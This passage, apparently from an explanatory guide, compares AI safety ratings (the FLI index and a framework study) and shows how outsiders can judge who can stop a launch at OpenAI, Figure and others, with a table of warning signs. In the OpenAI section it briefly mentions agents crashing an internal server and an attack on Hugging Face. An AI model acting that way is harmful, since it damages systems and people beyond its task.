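| Naver | 10% | 18% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Z.ai | Not rated | Not rated | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Not rated | D- (0.87) | D- |
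| DeepSeek | Not rated | Not rated | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | F (0.33) | F |

The numerical scores are more useful than the letter grades. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because it scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one sentence in the institute's report still lists its grade as C+. The highest grade in any area was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing, and no company got above a D+ for existential safety.

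Three of the governance grade's four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. The part on safety frameworks is more useful to a customer who wants to know who can stop a launch. In it, the reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

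### What the ratings miss

Both ratings mostly grade what companies disclose, so a company with good safety practices but little documentation can score below one that makes strong commitments and breaks them. xAI got 75% for encouraging staff to speak up because it promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers, yet Devin Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him for his safety complaints. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI also released Grok 4 without a safety report, despite having committed to share its test results.

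The index's broader evidence only partly solves this problem. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, the first it had missed since the index began, and its grade fell from a D to an F. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor safety work from poor disclosure and must assume that companies' official reports are true. The framework study is similarly limited because it checks whether a company promises an audit but not whether the auditor is any good.

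The two ratings can also disagree because they measure different things. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in the framework study, which rewards explicit promises, but was well behind it in the index, which also counts research and test results. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A careful company could reasonably oppose that policy, but one indicator out of 37 probably has little effect on its grade.

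Neither rating covers Figure, Apptronik or the thousands of small companies that build on other developers' models. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use, so a hospital still has to test the assistant it plans to buy.

The ratings are most useful as a collection of evidence. The index includes the five companies' full survey answers, and the survey covers outside testers' financial ties to the company. When a company cites an outside test, it is also worth asking whether the evaluators could publish their findings without interference, because none of the 12 companies in the framework study had promised this.

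### OpenAI

OpenAI has published enough for an outsider to fill in most of the five lines. Its Preparedness Framework covers who sets the standard and who decides on release. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 75% for its release procedure and 90% each for its Safety Advisory Group and board committee, but nothing for internal audit or an executive risk officer. The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to OpenAI is to change the leaders' power to override the advisory group.

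There is evidence beyond published rules that someone can stop a launch. The board's safety committee requested two delays, and there was a slowdown in August 2026. These look like costly decisions, but the public record doesn't show which models the committee delayed or who ordered the slowdown.

OpenAI's record is weakest on telling the right people about a problem in time, because it is still unclear whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face.

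OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This is a weakness, because a model can do damage inside a company before its public release. But OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may do the same or worse. A reader who marks OpenAI down for this answer should not rate its rivals higher for saying nothing about it.

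An investor could reasonably conclude that OpenAI has working ways to delay a launch, but that nobody outside can tell whether the people who can use them get warnings early enough. The most helpful facts to know would be the date the committee learned that agents had crashed an internal server, the title of the person who ordered the August slowdown, and the number of staff who work for the committee. OpenAI reorganises its safety teams so often that a judgement more than a few months old may be out of date.

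### Figure

Figure, the robot maker, is much harder to judge despite its high valuation. Most of what outsiders know about its safety work comes from Robert Gruendel's lawsuit. Based on his complaint, several of the five lines would have bad answers, but Figure denies his claims, so a fair reader would mark each of those answers "alleged."

The public accounts of the case also end with the dispute over his dismissal. They don't show who now does his job, whether a director is responsible for safety, or whether the robots have a reliable emergency stop. These gaps don't prove neglect, so the right grade for Figure is "unknown" rather than F. A robot maker may share its risk assessments only with factory customers, and a company in a lawsuit has good reason to keep quiet.

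A factory owner considering Figure's robots can learn more by asking for the risk assessment for her building, the injury log and a demonstration of the emergency stop. Ten successful stops in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the stop fails less than about a quarter of the time. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 in a row, so she also needs Figure's own test records.

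An investor should ask for the versions of the safety roadmap from before and after the 2025 funding round. A recruit could ask whether the current head of product safety can order people away from a running robot, and when she last did so. Journalists can follow the court file, where test results and internal messages may become public. If Figure answered these questions well, it would deserve more trust than a company that has published many policies but has no examples of using them.

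A short published framework would not help an outsider much. Magic, a startup that builds AI for programmers, has one, which Stelling and colleagues scored at 50% for its release procedure but zero for naming the people responsible for particular risks.

### Warning signs

Outsiders can check for some warning signs in dated documents and job pages. Each sign has a possible innocent explanation, and a specific question can usually help determine whether that explanation is correct.

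| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| The top safety post stays vacant, or an interim holds it for months | Good candidates are scarce | Who can stop a launch today, and did she review the last one? |
| The safety framework changes just before a launch | The update was due, or the old thresholds measured the wrong thing | Would the new model have passed under the old version? |
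| The safety report appears after the release | Staff had finished the tests but were still removing sensitive details | When did the last test end, and who read the results before the launch? |
| "We will" becomes "we may" | Lawyers fear penalties for breaking a published promise | Does an internal rule still require it, and can you show me? |
| The framework no longer names the body that decides | The company reorganises often and wants to avoid constant rewriting | Which body approved the last release, and who chaired it? |
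| Several safety staff leave within a few months | Rivals pay more, or staff can finally sell their shares | How many have you replaced, and can I speak to one who left? |

Outsiders can easily check how a company has changed its safety framework, but the changes are hard to interpret. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, left out the draft's thresholds and turned several firm commitments into things xAI "may" do. The company might have decided that the old thresholds were poor measures, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for changes of this kind.

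They also found that Google DeepMind had replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". This could mean anything from weaker oversight to a simple reorganisation. Anthropic made a bigger change than either of these when it removed its pledge to pause, but it published its reasons at length, so outsiders could at least challenge them.

A single warning sign is weak evidence. Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of showing each of the six signs in a given year, and a careless one has a 40% chance. If the signs are independent, the careful company will show at least one in about 47% of years, but three or more in fewer than 2%. The careless company will show three or more in about 46% of years.

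The signs often share a cause. One reorganisation can leave a safety post vacant, prompt several people to resign and remove a committee's name from the framework. Three signs from the same month may therefore be little more worrying than one, and the best follow-up question is why the company reorganised.
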